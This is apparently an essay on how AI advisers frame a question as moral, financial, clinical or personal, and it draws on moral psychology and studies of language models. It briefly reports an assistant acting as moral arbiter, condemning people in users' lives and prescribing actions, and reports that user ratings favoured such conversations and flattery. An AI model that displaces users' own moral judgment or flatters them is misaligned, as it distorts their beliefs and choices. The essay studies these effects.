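# Moralization and depoliticization in how AI advisers categorize issues

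## What it means for an adviser to categorize an issue

An adviser is a person or an AI system that someone asks for guidance on what to do or think. Whoever answers a question also decides what category it belongs to. Whether to eat meat, for instance, can be treated as a moral question, a medical one, an economic one or a matter of taste, and the category affects which reasons seem relevant. Psychologists have studied how a preference turns into a matter of right and wrong, and political theorists have studied how public questions come to be left to experts. Both groups mostly studied human speakers such as campaigners, officials and doctors. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a very large number of people have also begun asking language-model assistants for advice, so it now matters how those assistants categorize questions.

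### The care-home question

Suppose a woman tells an assistant about her mother, who is 84 and lives alone. The mother has fallen twice this winter and sometimes forgets to eat. The daughter works full time, lives forty minutes away and drives over most evenings. Her brother lives abroad and phones. The mother has said more than once that she wants to stay in her own flat until she dies. Should the daughter move her into a care home?

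Five short answers follow, and every one of them recommends the move.

"You owe your mother safety and company, and evening visits no longer give her either. Find a good home, choose it with her, and keep visiting." This advice treats the move as a matter of duty. That makes it relevant what a child owes a parent, and so what the brother owes, and whether the mother has a right to refuse. The advice doesn't address fees or whether a home can do anything about the falls.

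An adviser might say, "Once you add up paid carers, alterations to the flat and the hours you are losing at work, a care home is cheaper. Sell the flat and move her." This advice treats the decision as a question of money, so the mother's wish to stay counts only if someone puts a price on it.

An adviser might tell a daughter, "Every family handles this differently and there is no wrong answer. You seem to be leaning towards the move, so trust that." The adviser is treating the move as a personal choice, to be settled by the daughter's inclination. The adviser might mention her mother's wish as one more preference in the family, but would not consider that the daughter could be leaning the wrong way.

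An AI adviser treats a care decision as a matter of clinical need when it says, "Two falls and missed meals in one winter suggest needs that visits can't cover. Residential care is the appropriate level of support." This category covers injury, nutrition and memory. It leaves out whether an 84-year-old may accept a higher risk of falling to keep living at home, which a balance test can't determine.

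"You sound worn out. Moving her will take a weight off you, and the guilt you feel is normal and will pass." This answer treats the issue as one of stress. Its main fact is the daughter's exhaustion, which the clinical answer left out. Her guilt becomes a symptom she should wait out, whereas on the duty reading it might be a sign that she really does owe her mother something.

Real answers usually mix these categories, and they should. Cost can matter morally, for example, because money spent on fees can't go to the grandchildren. But comparing the pure versions makes it easy to see that agreement on "move her" is shallow. The financial answer reverses if the fees double, and the clinical answer reverses if the falls stop. If the mother is fully lucid and says no, the answer based on duty becomes harder to defend, but the financial calculation and the clinical assessment don't change. The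 category also affects whether the daughter is directed to her mother and brother, an accountant, a doctor, a counsellor, or nobody.

### Category and verdict

The verdict is the adviser's answer to the question, here "move her", and the category is the kind of question the adviser takes it to be. Neither determines the other. An adviser thinking about duty could just as well conclude that a daughter should respect her mother's wish and keep her at home, and an adviser comparing costs could recommend paid carers if prices were different.

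An experiment on AI advice, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, uses a similar distinction between the decision a reply recommends and the value behind it. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) wrote replies to everyday dilemmas, pairing each of two possible decisions with each of two possible values. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. A reply could recommend the party because going shows care for the friend, or because it demonstrates competence and helps one's reputation. Separate annotators had to identify both the recommendation and the value correctly at least 85% of the time, so readers can evidently tell the two apart.

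The researchers then gave 121 people in the US and UK a values questionnaire and showed them three chatbots' replies to eight dilemmas. When asked which bot they would consult, participants did not choose solely by whether it supported the decision their values favoured. They picked the bot that argued from their values for the opposite decision 40% of the time, the bot that matched both their values and the favoured decision 31% of the time, and the bot that matched only the decision 29% of the time.

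The last two numbers matter more for the care-home case. Those two bots gave the same verdict for different reasons, and participants showed no detectable preference between them. People may care less about an adviser's reasoning once its verdict matches what they expected, but the study can't establish that. Park and colleagues varied the values behind a reply, which is narrower than varying its category, although contrasting "care" with "reputation" comes close. They recorded which adviser people chose but not what people went on to think about.

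### Naming, judging and urging

"Bringing morality into it" can mean several things. An adviser might tell the daughter that part of her question is about what she owes her mother, which calls the question moral but leaves the answer to her. It might instead make a judgment, telling her that moving a lucid woman against her will would be wrong. Or it might urge that judgment on her by asking how she could live with herself after abandoning her own mother, which is usually called "moralizing."

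Calling a question moral is separate from judging it, and an adviser can do either alone. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found some in which it acted as a moral arbiter. It labelled people in the user's life "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and prescribed what to do about the relationship, without directing users back to their own values. "Narcissistic" sounds like a diagnosis, but in a conversation about whether to leave someone, it is also a condemnation.

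Moralization is the process by which people come to see a preference or a neutral matter as a moral one, as when someone who disliked smoke comes to think smoking near children is wrong. Amoralization is the reverse process, in which a moral attitude turns back into a preference or a practical matter.

Depoliticization means presenting or arranging an issue so that it no longer appears open to collective choice. All five answers missed the political side of the daughter's question, which is whether the public should pay for enough home care that her mother could stay at home. An adviser that helps her choose between care homes treats the existing supply of care as if it could not be changed.

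### How assistants come to answer as they do

A language-model assistant is a chat program built on a large language model, which learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Prediction alone does not make a useful adviser, so developers train the model further. Sharma and colleagues describe the common method. Developers first collect people's judgments about which answers are better, and use them to train a second model, called the preference model, to predict what people will like. They then adjust the assistant towards answers that the preference model scores highly.

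Developers also write down how they want the assistant to behave, in documents they call specifications or constitutions, and use these to generate training material. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an example. To make Claude flatter people less when they asked about relationships, Anthropic staff constructed artificial scenarios and had Claude write two responses to each. A separate copy of Claude graded how well the responses followed the company's constitution.

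Either kind of training could shape the category of an answer without anyone intending it. If worried, tired people tend to prefer the comforting reply to the care-home question, a preference model will learn to favour the stress reading. This example is hypothetical, but there is evidence that user approval can favour problematic conversations. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, including those where the user leaves moral judgments to the assistant. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among conversations that users had rated, the moderate and severe cases got more thumbs-up than the baseline. They also note that most preference data capture what people like in the short term.

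The written rules focus instead on whose moral judgment should prevail. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In a March 2026 explanation of the document, OpenAI wrote that it wants models to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from the company, developers and users. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of the social good, it said, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This leaves open how a model should respond to a daughter who asks about her mother and never mentions right or wrong.

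Anthropic's measure of flattery has the same gap. Its classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept praise proportionate and spoke frankly. A firm, frank answer would pass whether it was about fees or duty.

### How many people ask

OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 1.2 billion in early December 2026, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. *Brainrot* (2026) summarises a study by OpenAI and the US National Bureau of Economic Research that found about 70% of ChatGPT traffic was unrelated to work, and that practical guidance, writing and seeking information made up nearly 78% of use.

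*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February. About half (49%) use chatbots, and 24% use them daily. In August 2024, 33% said they had ever used one, in answer to a slightly different question. A fifth of all adults get medical advice from chatbots, and a tenth go to them for emotional support or advice. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from them (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

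People also seem more willing to take advice from an assistant than to let it act for them. Park and colleagues offered participants help with new tasks. Participants turned down every bot in 12% of choices when the bots would serve as consultants, and in 38% when the bots would act on their behalf.

Anthropic took a random sample of 1 million real conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In roughly 38,000 of those, or 6%, people asked what they personally should do. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these, career for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. The scheme had nine domains, and ethics was one of the five smaller ones, along with parenting, legal matters, spirituality and personal development.

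Where a conversation touched several domains, Anthropic filed it under the most prominent one, so we can't conclude that few of these people had a moral question. The care-home question could go under health, finance or relationships, and would then not count as ethics. The researchers needed some such rule to count anything, but it is a small, harmless example of the problem discussed here, since a question with a moral side isn't counted as moral when another side is more prominent.

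Anthropic also acknowledges that it cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked otherwise. In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned other sources of support, such as family, friends or professionals.

Human advisers also categorize questions, but the person asking chooses the category when she chooses the adviser. Someone who consults an accountant knows she will get an accountant's answer, and if she wants to hear about duty she can go to a priest or a sister. With a general-purpose assistant, she doesn't know in advance which category it will use. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) draws a related contrast between a search engine, which returns a list of visibly different sources, and a chatbot, which typically returns one response with choices about what to include and which perspectives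 to emphasise already made. The user may not learn that another framing exists, and she has to think of one before she can ask for it.

### The long reflection and the claim to be tested

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, already safe from catastrophe, works out what is of value before it does anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. In Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), quoted in the forum post *What is existential security*, it is the second of three phases, after humanity has brought existential risk down for good and before it sets about achieving its potential. MacAskill now treats it, in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), as one possible form of a broader goal, a society well placed to steer itself towards a good future, whatever that turns out to be. Suggested lengths run from centuries to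 millions of years, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection*. The entry also records the main objection, from Felix Stocker and Robin Hanson, that nearly eliminating existential risk would itself take large, irreversible decisions of the kind the reflection is supposed to consider first. In interviews from 2018, collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill suggests that AI systems do moral philosophy and supply arguments, while humans keep the judgment of right and wrong or hand it over only gradually. That division of labour assumes people can tell which questions call for a moral judgment. If the AI systems they consult treat settling other star systems as an engineering problem, the decision could be made without anyone asking humans whether it is right.

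The claim to be tested is that an adviser's choice of category can determine whether people deliberate morally about an issue at all, whatever verdict the adviser gives. The modest form of the claim is about one conversation, in which the daughter who gets the money answer weighs fees and wages and never asks herself what she owes her mother. The ambitious form is about whole societies, in which so many people consult similar assistants that they stop arguing over some questions as moral ones. The modest form could be true even if the ambitious one is false. But the modest form is not obvious either, because the daughter has heard her mother say that she wants to stay in her flat, and may well remember this whether or not the assistant mentions it.

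## How people and language models tell moral questions from matters of convention and personal choice

Judging that an adviser put a question in the wrong category requires a way to tell which category is right. The answer about fees, for example, failed the daughter only if her question was also a moral one. Developmental psychologists have had a test for this since the 1970s, but other psychologists and philosophers have argued for decades about whether it works.

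### Three domains and the questions that separate them

The test comes from Elliot Turiel, a student of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. Kohlberg thought that children under about six take "wrong" to mean little more than "likely to be punished". Turiel suspected that they already knew the difference between hitting someone and breaking a dress code. With colleagues such as Larry Nucci and Judith Smetana, he developed social domain theory, in which a "domain" is roughly what this report calls a category. The philosophers Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich review this work in *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

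A researcher tells a child a short story in which someone breaks a rule, and asks whether that was wrong and how serious it was. The researcher then asks whether it would still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it, or if it happened at a school in another country. Finally, the child explains why it was wrong.

Suppose a girl wants a swing and pushes a boy off it. Most children say this is wrong even if the teacher allows it, and wrong at other schools too, because the boy got hurt. Turiel calls such a judgment moral. If a boy wears ordinary clothes to a school that requires a uniform, children also say he did wrong, but they think it would be fine if the school dropped the rule, and fine at other schools. They treat the uniform as a convention, a rule that helps people coordinate and that the right authority can change.

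The personal domain covers acts that mainly affect the person who does them, such as a girl going for a walk dressed entirely in blue. Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, used this story to identify children who weren't paying attention, since any child who was listening should call the girl's behavior perfectly OK.

| | Pushing a boy off a swing | Skipping the school uniform | Dressing all in blue |
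|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | Moral | Conventional | Personal |
| Is it wrong? | Yes, and serious | Yes, but less serious | No |
| If the authority allowed it? | Still wrong | Fine | No permission needed |
| In another country? | Still wrong | Fine | Fine |
| Usual reason | Someone got hurt | Rules, order, custom | It is her own business |

Most children can tell clear moral cases from clear conventional ones by age four, as Turiel argued and contrary to Kohlberg's view. Researchers have found the same pattern in several countries and religions, and in autistic children.

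The test shows what kind of judgment someone is making, but not whether the judgment is correct. For example, a man who thinks it is wrong for women to work, in every country and regardless of the law, is making a moral judgment by this test, even though it is a bad one.

Under this test, different parts of the care-home question fall into different categories. If the daughter thinks it would be wrong to move her lucid mother by force in any country, even where the law allowed it, she is treating that part as moral. Whether she ought to visit on Sundays may be a matter of family custom, and which armchair to bring is her mother's personal choice. So even if domain theory is entirely right, an adviser who puts the whole question in one category will get some of it wrong.

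### Acts that offend but hurt nobody

Turiel also held that moral judgments are about harm, justice or rights. In 1987 Richard Shweder and colleagues challenged this with interviews in Chicago and in the Indian temple town of Bhubaneswar. They asked about a widow who eats fish two or three times a week, and about an eldest son who has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. The Americans saw nothing wrong in either, but the Hindu participants thought both were serious, and their answers to the follow-up questions suggested that they saw them as moral violations.

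Turiel and his colleagues replied that the Hindu participants believed these acts did harm. The participants thought fish would stimulate the widow's sexual appetite and lead her to offend her dead husband's spirit, and that the son's meal would keep his father's soul from salvation. If that explains the result, both groups took morality to be about harm but disagreed about what causes it.

Haidt and colleagues tried to settle the matter by writing stories about offensive but victimless acts and asking people whether anyone was hurt. In one story, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags. In another, a family cooks and eats their dog after a car kills it. In a third, a man buys a dead chicken, has sex with it, then cooks and eats it.

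They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and in two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre and Recife. In each city they interviewed 30 adults and 30 children of high social class, and the same number of each of low social class. Only the adults heard the chicken story. After each story the interviewer asked, among other things, whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether a country has a bad custom if people there often act the same way as the person in the story.

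Class made a large difference. In Recife, the poorer adults judged the offensive acts wrong in any country 70% of the time, compared with 26% for the university students. The figures were 64% and 29% in Porto Alegre, and 63% and 14% in Philadelphia. In each city, 87% of the poorer adults judged what the man did with the chicken wrong in any country, compared with 23% of the Philadelphia students.

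Hidden beliefs about harm don't seem to explain this. Adults named a victim other than the person acting in only 13% of cases. When Haidt and colleagues kept only answers in which the participant had called the act harmless but said seeing it would bother them, the gap between the classes remained, at 60% against 10% in Philadelphia.

Turiel's group rejects the study's question about punishment as a test of moral judgment, since people also punish breaches of convention. The study's own figures support this objection. Among the poorer Philadelphians, 83% would stop or punish the boy without a uniform, yet only 10% thought his act wrong in every country. Answers to the question about other countries may partly reflect a reluctance to call any foreign custom bad, since only 72% of all adults said that pushing a child off a swing was wrong everywhere. The interviewers never asked whether permission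 from an authority would make a difference. The study also doesn't separate class from race or student status, because the richer Philadelphians were White students stopped on a university walkway and the poorer ones were Black passers-by outside a McDonald's.

Later studies disagree about whether moral judgments depend on perceived harm. The philosopher Shaun Nichols had found that people condemned a dinner guest who spat in his glass before drinking from it, even if the host allowed spitting. When Edward Royzman and colleagues repeated this in 2009 and asked about harm, 71% said that the act negatively affected the other guests. Royzman et al. (2011) report that perceived harm, broadly understood, predicted such judgments better than negative feelings did. But Berniūnas and colleagues (2016 and 2020) tested acts such as eating a pet dog and defecating in a Buddhist temple, asking participants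 about harm as well as Turiel's questions about authority and other places. Participants gave the moral pattern of answers for many acts they called harmless. This design addresses both of the earlier complaints, so it seems the better evidence, although Machery and Stich still think the question needs more careful work.

In Turiel's own 1991 study of American students, a substantial number judged incest wrong everywhere, regardless of the law, but explained this by nature, religion or custom and seldom mentioned harm. He and his colleagues decided to reserve the word "moral" for the clear cases, so the link between morality and harm is partly a matter of definition.

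### Harms that people accept when an authority allows them

Until 2007, researchers had tested people's judgments about harm almost entirely with playground examples, such as pulling hair, even when the participants were imprisoned murderers. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) asked 1,635 people online about more adult kinds of harm. Each person read two versions of one story and said whether the act was OK in each.

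In one story, a teacher spanks a boy who keeps hitting other children. 5% of respondents said this was OK when the law and her principal prohibited spanking, and 44% did when both allowed it. In another, a sergeant threatens and physically abuses trainee commandos during mock interrogations. Approval was 9% when his superiors had forbidden this and 58% when they had allowed it. Permission also raised approval of an officer whipping a sailor from 6% to 22%, and of hitting from 14% to 52%.

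Judgments also depended on when the act took place. Many participants accepted the whipping of a drunken sailor if it happened 300 years ago but rejected it on a modern ship. The gap was small for slavery, with 11% accepting it in ancient Greece and Rome and 7% in the American South.

These results damage Turiel's view less than they first appear to. In four of the six stories about authority, most participants still said the act was not OK even when the authority allowed it. Permission can also change what is being judged. A recruit who joins a unit that openly uses rough interrogations has some idea of what he is agreeing to, and a sergeant who uses them against orders has disobeyed as well as hurt someone. A participant who changes her answer may be reacting to the consent or the disobedience, and might still think hurting people is wrong regardless of the rules. The order in which people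 read the two versions also affected most of the results, and Kelly and colleagues weren't sure how to interpret that. Sousa, Holbrook and Piazza criticized the study, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied in *On the Morality of Harm*.

Still, a jump from 5% to 44% is large. Some people do let an authority decide whether a harm is acceptable. That could matter for AI advisers if users take "this is standard practice" as permission, but Kelly and colleagues tested laws, principals and superior officers, not chatbots.

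### Whether morality has a border

Moral judgment might be what philosophers call a natural kind, a category whose boundary people can discover. Water is an example, because chemists found that undisputed samples share a structure, H2O, and could then use it to decide whether doubtful samples were water. Similarly, if clear cases of moral judgment all share a set of features (the act is judged wrong everywhere and whatever an authority says), and these features reliably occur together, psychologists could use them to decide the unclear cases.

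The studies above are a problem for this idea because they show that the features do not always occur together. Many of Haidt's participants judged an act wrong everywhere without seeing any harm in it, and many of Kelly's accepted a harm once an authority had allowed it. Stich argued in 2019 that findings like Kelly's are a major challenge to treating moral judgment as a natural kind. He and Machery are more cautious in their joint entry, where they call the question open.

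Defenders have two main replies. Victor Kumar points out that the features of a natural kind need only tend to occur together, so a few exceptions prove little. Royzman and colleagues suggested in 2014 that some of the exceptions come from poor reasoning. In their experiment, people who scored low on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pajamas to work would be wrong even in a culture that had agreed to allow it, perhaps because they had trouble imagining such a culture. Royzman and colleagues also speculated that this explains the class differences Haidt found, but they didn't compare richer and poorer people. Machery and Stich advise scepticism about that explanation. They also note that researchers have hardly ever used the moral/conventional test on many things that people around the world condemn, such as blasphemy, apostasy and marrying a cousin.

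Sackris, in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, argues that recent work has led many to conclude that moral judgment isn't a distinctive kind of judgment. If they are right, separating it from convention matters less than both sides of the debate assume. Southwood's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, published in *Mind*, keeps the distinction but bases it on whether social practices ground the judgment. Two sisters might agree that they should take their mother in, one because families in their community do that and the other because their mother needs them. Applied here, Southwood's view would make the first judgment conventional and the second moral, although the verdict is the same.

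Psychologists can also do without a shared border. They can measure moral conviction instead, which needs only each person's view of her own attitude.

The everyday questions people bring to an adviser may be especially hard to classify as moral, conventional or personal. In *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas*, Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022) analysed posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Most of the dilemmas combined at least two topics, such as family and money, and many arose where ordinary conventions conflicted. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the distinction between morality and convention is less stark than some have supposed. However, people who post on the forum already suspect that someone is to blame, which may not be true of someone who asks an assistant what a care home costs.

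Some cases remain clear even if nobody can agree on a border. The dispute doesn't make unprovoked violence a matter of etiquette, and an adviser who treats it that way has made a mistake. The test questions also remain useful individually. The daughter can say whether anyone would be hurt, and whether permission would make it all right, without knowing what the word "moral" covers. So an adviser can fail her by leaving out something she would herself count as a reason, wherever the border lies.

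Because people disagree about which matters are moral and which are personal, advisers should also be careful about whose distinction they adopt. Of Haidt's six adult groups, students at an elite American university judged the fewest offensive acts to be wrong everywhere. An adviser that copied their judgments would often tell the poorer participants that an act they considered plainly wrong was a private choice.

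### What language models do with the category

Language models learn from text in which people often call things wrong, rude, risky or ugly. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) asked whether models distinguish between these kinds of judgment, and whether doing so affects their verdicts. They used 14 open-weight models, which researchers can download and inspect. The models had 1 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards.

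The researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a word or so. One moral pair was "Comforting a crying child at the playground" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground". Other pairs involved etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host of a party), prudence (inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip), taste, or the quality of evidence. Five people rated how much each pair concerned morality, on a scale from 0 to 3, without knowing its intended category. The retained moral pairs averaged 2.8, and the other pairs averaged 0.2.

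Liga and colleagues tested whether the models could name the standard by adding "is a matter of" after each phrase and checking which label the model ranked as most likely to come next. Five example sentences beforehand showed the available labels. The top-ranked label matched the annotators' standard 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

The models also passed a harder test, which paired phrases that describe nearly the same act but differ in who bears the consequence, such as "driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt" and the same phrase with "your own seatbelt." In 84% of these comparisons, the models gave more probability to the moral words when the consequence fell on other people. This distinction is close to the one Nucci uses to define the personal domain.

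The researchers then looked for the parts of a model that produce its verdicts. A model contains hundreds of components called attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the place where the model chooses the next one. For each head, the researchers ran the model on the phrase about mocking the child, but replaced that head's output with what it had produced for the phrase about comforting. If the model's answer then moved towards approval, the head had been carrying part of the verdict.

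In each model, the researchers selected the ten heads that an initial search had linked most strongly to moral answers. These heads contributed the same share to moral judgments as to judgments about things like a rude guest or a forgotten tent. The ratio between moral and other pairs was 1.00, with a margin of error from 0.92 to 1.07. Disabling the ten heads removed about 23% of a typical model's preference for the better phrase on moral pairs and about 28% on the others. This suggests that the heads are not a special moral faculty, which should contribute less to non-moral judgments.

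Finally, Liga and colleagues removed the category information from eight of the smaller models by deleting the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to moral words or swapping it for the pattern of another standard. In seven of them, the preference for the better phrase in moral pairs fell by only 2 to 11%. In a related experiment, they strengthened the signal that separates moral phrases from the rest. All 14 models became more likely to call a matter moral, but they also became more negative about everything, including things unrelated to morality.

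Recognizing that a question is moral affects these models' verdicts only slightly. An adviser that works this way could give a sensible verdict on the care home even without recognizing the question as moral, so a good verdict is weak evidence that the adviser categorized the question well.

The findings may not apply to today's leading assistants, which are much larger and hold conversations, whereas the tested models only completed short phrases. The ten heads also clearly mattered in only about half of the models when they had to choose between two options. For the question of categories, the main limitation is the choice of phrases. The researchers dropped 15 of their 242 rated pairs because a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one. The experiment needed clear cases, but the care-home question has this same ambiguity, so the 81 to 92% result is weak evidence of how models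 would handle it. The five labels also leave out personal choice. Each applies only when one option is better than the other, so the study can't show whether models recognize when something is up to the user.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, found more evidence of a distinct moral category. Reblitz-Richardson trained simple classifiers to detect six kinds of moral concern, such as care, fairness and loyalty, in the internal activity of three open models. The classifiers differed but overlapped, with an average similarity of 0.26 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.013 for a comparable set of non-moral concepts. Reblitz-Richardson has not ruled out that the moral concerns overlap because they are emotionally charged. The two findings are compatible, since a model can store the fact that a topic is moral but make little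 use of it when judging.

### Whether models notice the moral features of a messy case

Labelling a six-word phrase is easier than finding the moral considerations in a long and cluttered story, an ability philosophers call moral sensitivity. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) introduces MORPH-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 short cases for testing this ability. A language model wrote the cases to cover many combinations of moral concerns in personal, professional and public life.

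Answers about morality are hard to score because people disagree about which are right, and using another model to mark them assumes that it has the ability being tested. Kilov and colleagues tested for consistency instead. They asked eight recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to list the morally relevant features of each case. Then they added irrelevant material, such as an emotional story, extra details or an old chat about something else, and asked again. A model that can identify what matters morally should give much the same list both times.

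A separate program converted the lists to numbers to compare their meaning, scoring a perfect match as 1. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, so a score in that range means the lists shared nothing specific to the case. With the clutter added, the eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. A much weaker model scored at or below 0.61 in several conditions, which suggests the measure can detect serious failures.

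The clutter did often change how many features the models listed. Kilov and colleagues think the models were dividing up the same content differently, but they acknowledge that the comparison may be too coarse to catch real changes. This is a serious possibility because the scoring finds the best match for each feature and then averages. Suppose a model lists ten features of the care-home case, but with clutter added it omits the mother's wish to stay in her flat. If the other nine features match at 0.88 and the closest match for the omitted one is 0.61, the average is still 0.85, near the top of the observed range, even though the model has left out perhaps the most important consideration.

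Kilov and colleagues also point out that a model can be consistent without being correct. A model that answered every case with "harm, honesty and fairness are at stake" would be consistent but useless. The researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on uncluttered cases.

The benchmark's biggest limitation as evidence about AI advisers is that its prompts include an instruction to look for moral features. Its results therefore can't show whether the model would look for them when a user asks only about fees. There is other evidence on what assistants bring up unprompted.

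Kilov and colleagues present their result as an answer to more pessimistic studies, including one from 2025 that Kilov also led. Another is *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), which supplied some of the stories that Kilov's team used as clutter. Shaw and colleagues put short pleasant, neutral or unpleasant stories, such as one about a picnic or a foul smell, before moral choices, some of them as easy as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. In the easy cases, the unpleasant stories lowered the probability of a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, choosing the moral option by more than 30% on average. Another small model became over 20% more likely to call other people's everyday actions wrong. GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model they tested, was less affected, and the stories had no reliable effect on how it judged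 other people.

The two studies may not conflict. Kilov and colleagues used newer models and let them reason at length, while Shaw and colleagues used mostly small ones and, for the choices between two actions, allowed almost no room to reason. The studies also measured different things, lists of considerations in one and verdicts in the other. A model could list the same considerations whether or not it had read about a foul smell, and still give a different verdict.

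## How a preference becomes a moral conviction

The psychologist Paul Rozin used the term "moralization" for the process by which a preference becomes a moral conviction. Sixty years ago, most Americans treated smoking as a matter of taste, and many now think it is wrong to smoke near other people. If an AI adviser can influence this process, how it categorizes an issue may still affect the user's view of that issue after the conversation ends.

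### Smokers and vegetarians

*Moralization and Becoming a Vegetarian* (Rozin, Markwith and Stoess, 1997) describes moralization as turning a preference into a value, in one person or in a whole culture. Someone who has only a preference against olives doesn't mind if others eat them. But people make values part of their identity, pass them on to their children more reliably than tastes, and expect laws and institutions to support them.

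Smoking in the United States was Rozin's clearest case. Research on second-hand smoke supported the argument that smokers harm other people. Governments and employers could then restrict smoking, and individuals felt entitled to tell smokers off. In *The Process of Moralization* (1999), Rozin says that moralization seems more likely in mainly Protestant cultures, and when a habit harms children or is common in a stigmatized group. Harm to children is a good reason to think a habit is wrong, unlike the unpopularity of the people who have it.

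Rozin and colleagues studied the effects of moralization by comparing people who avoid meat for different reasons. In 1987 they collected questionnaires from about 100 people recruited through notices on a university campus and in a natural-food store. Of these, 36 had started avoiding meat for moral or ecological reasons and 26 for their health.

The moral group found meat more disgusting, scoring 9.9 on a combined disgust measure against 6.9 for the health group. The moral group also agreed with more of the 20 listed reasons for avoiding meat, including reasons unrelated to why they started. For example, they were more likely to believe that eating meat makes people aggressive. The two groups didn't differ reliably in how much they liked the taste, smell and look of meat, though Rozin and colleagues had expected the moral group to like them less.

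They also reported that the moral group rejected a wider range of animal foods, but this result is now in doubt. Nuijten (2025), in *Replicating the moralization of vegetarianism*, oversaw the review of a plan to repeat the study. The team that wrote the plan found that the original team had miscalculated some statistics. One hypothesis, apparently the one about the range of foods, failed when they recalculated it. The cause may be only a misprint, because the spread of scores printed for the moral group is larger than the scale allows. Ben De Groeve, who reviewed the plan, raised the more serious problem that Rozin's team counted "killing animals makes us aggressive" as a non-moral reason, though many people would call it a moral one. If so, some of the moral group's extra reasons are also moral.

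The study also can't show whether disgust leads people to moral vegetarianism or follows from it. Fessler and colleagues (2003) surveyed 945 adults and found that moral vegetarians were no more easily disgusted in general than other people who avoid meat. They concluded that the moral belief comes first and the disgust follows.

### Measuring moral conviction

Rozin's team decided for themselves which reasons were moral, whereas the psychologist Linda Skitka asks people whether their own attitudes are moral. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) defines a moral conviction as a person's belief that an attitude reflects their core beliefs about right and wrong. In a typical survey, people rate how much their feelings about an issue come from their deepest moral beliefs, from their sense of right and wrong, and from principles they consider moral. They rate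 each separately, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much).

Because each participant decides what counts as moral, the scale registers whatever people call moral, whether or not they have good grounds.

A moral conviction differs from a strong or extreme attitude. Suppose a man bitterly opposes a new road because it will halve the value of his house. He is certain of his view and cares a great deal about it, but he might answer 1 to all three questions. His neighbour might oppose the road only mildly, but entirely because it would destroy a poor family's home. Similarly, some people support legal abortion only because they want the option of ending an unwanted pregnancy, while others support it because they think it is wrong to deny a woman the choice.

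Moral conviction and the strength of an attitude tend to go together, but conviction still predicts how people behave after researchers control for the attitude's importance, certainty and extremity. Measures of strength sometimes predict the opposite. Skitka and colleagues therefore reject studies that use importance as a substitute for conviction.

### Harm, emotion and the push-pull model

Psychologists disagree about what turns an attitude into a conviction. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2018), Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that an act seems more immoral the more it appears to involve someone intentionally harming a vulnerable victim. They mean perceived harm, which people sense intuitively but which argument can change. On this theory, smoking would become a moral issue for someone who pictured a child breathing the smoke.

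Other researchers give emotion the main role. Daniel Wisneski and Skitka proposed that people moralize an issue after a "moral shock", an experience that stirs strong feelings about it, such as seeing a disturbing photograph.

*Understanding the Process of Moralization* (Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues, 2019) proposes a push-pull model that combines thought and feeling. A video, speech or conversation can prompt moral emotions and thoughts, which push a person towards seeing an issue as moral. One such thought is what Rozin called moral piggybacking, where someone connects the issue to a principle she already holds. For instance, she may believe that needless killing is wrong and realize that this could apply to eating meat. Pleasure, the wish to fit in and excuses such as "eating meat is natural" pull her back. So does reactance, the urge to resist when someone is obviously trying to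 change her mind. She settles somewhere between the push and the pull, and the next video or conversation starts the process again from there.

Feinberg and colleagues tested the model in three studies about eating meat. The first followed students through an introductory psychology course whose professor often discussed animal minds and suffering. Of the 135 students who answered all three questionnaires, 48 came to see eating meat as more of a moral issue. Another 40 already saw it that way, and 47 hardly changed.

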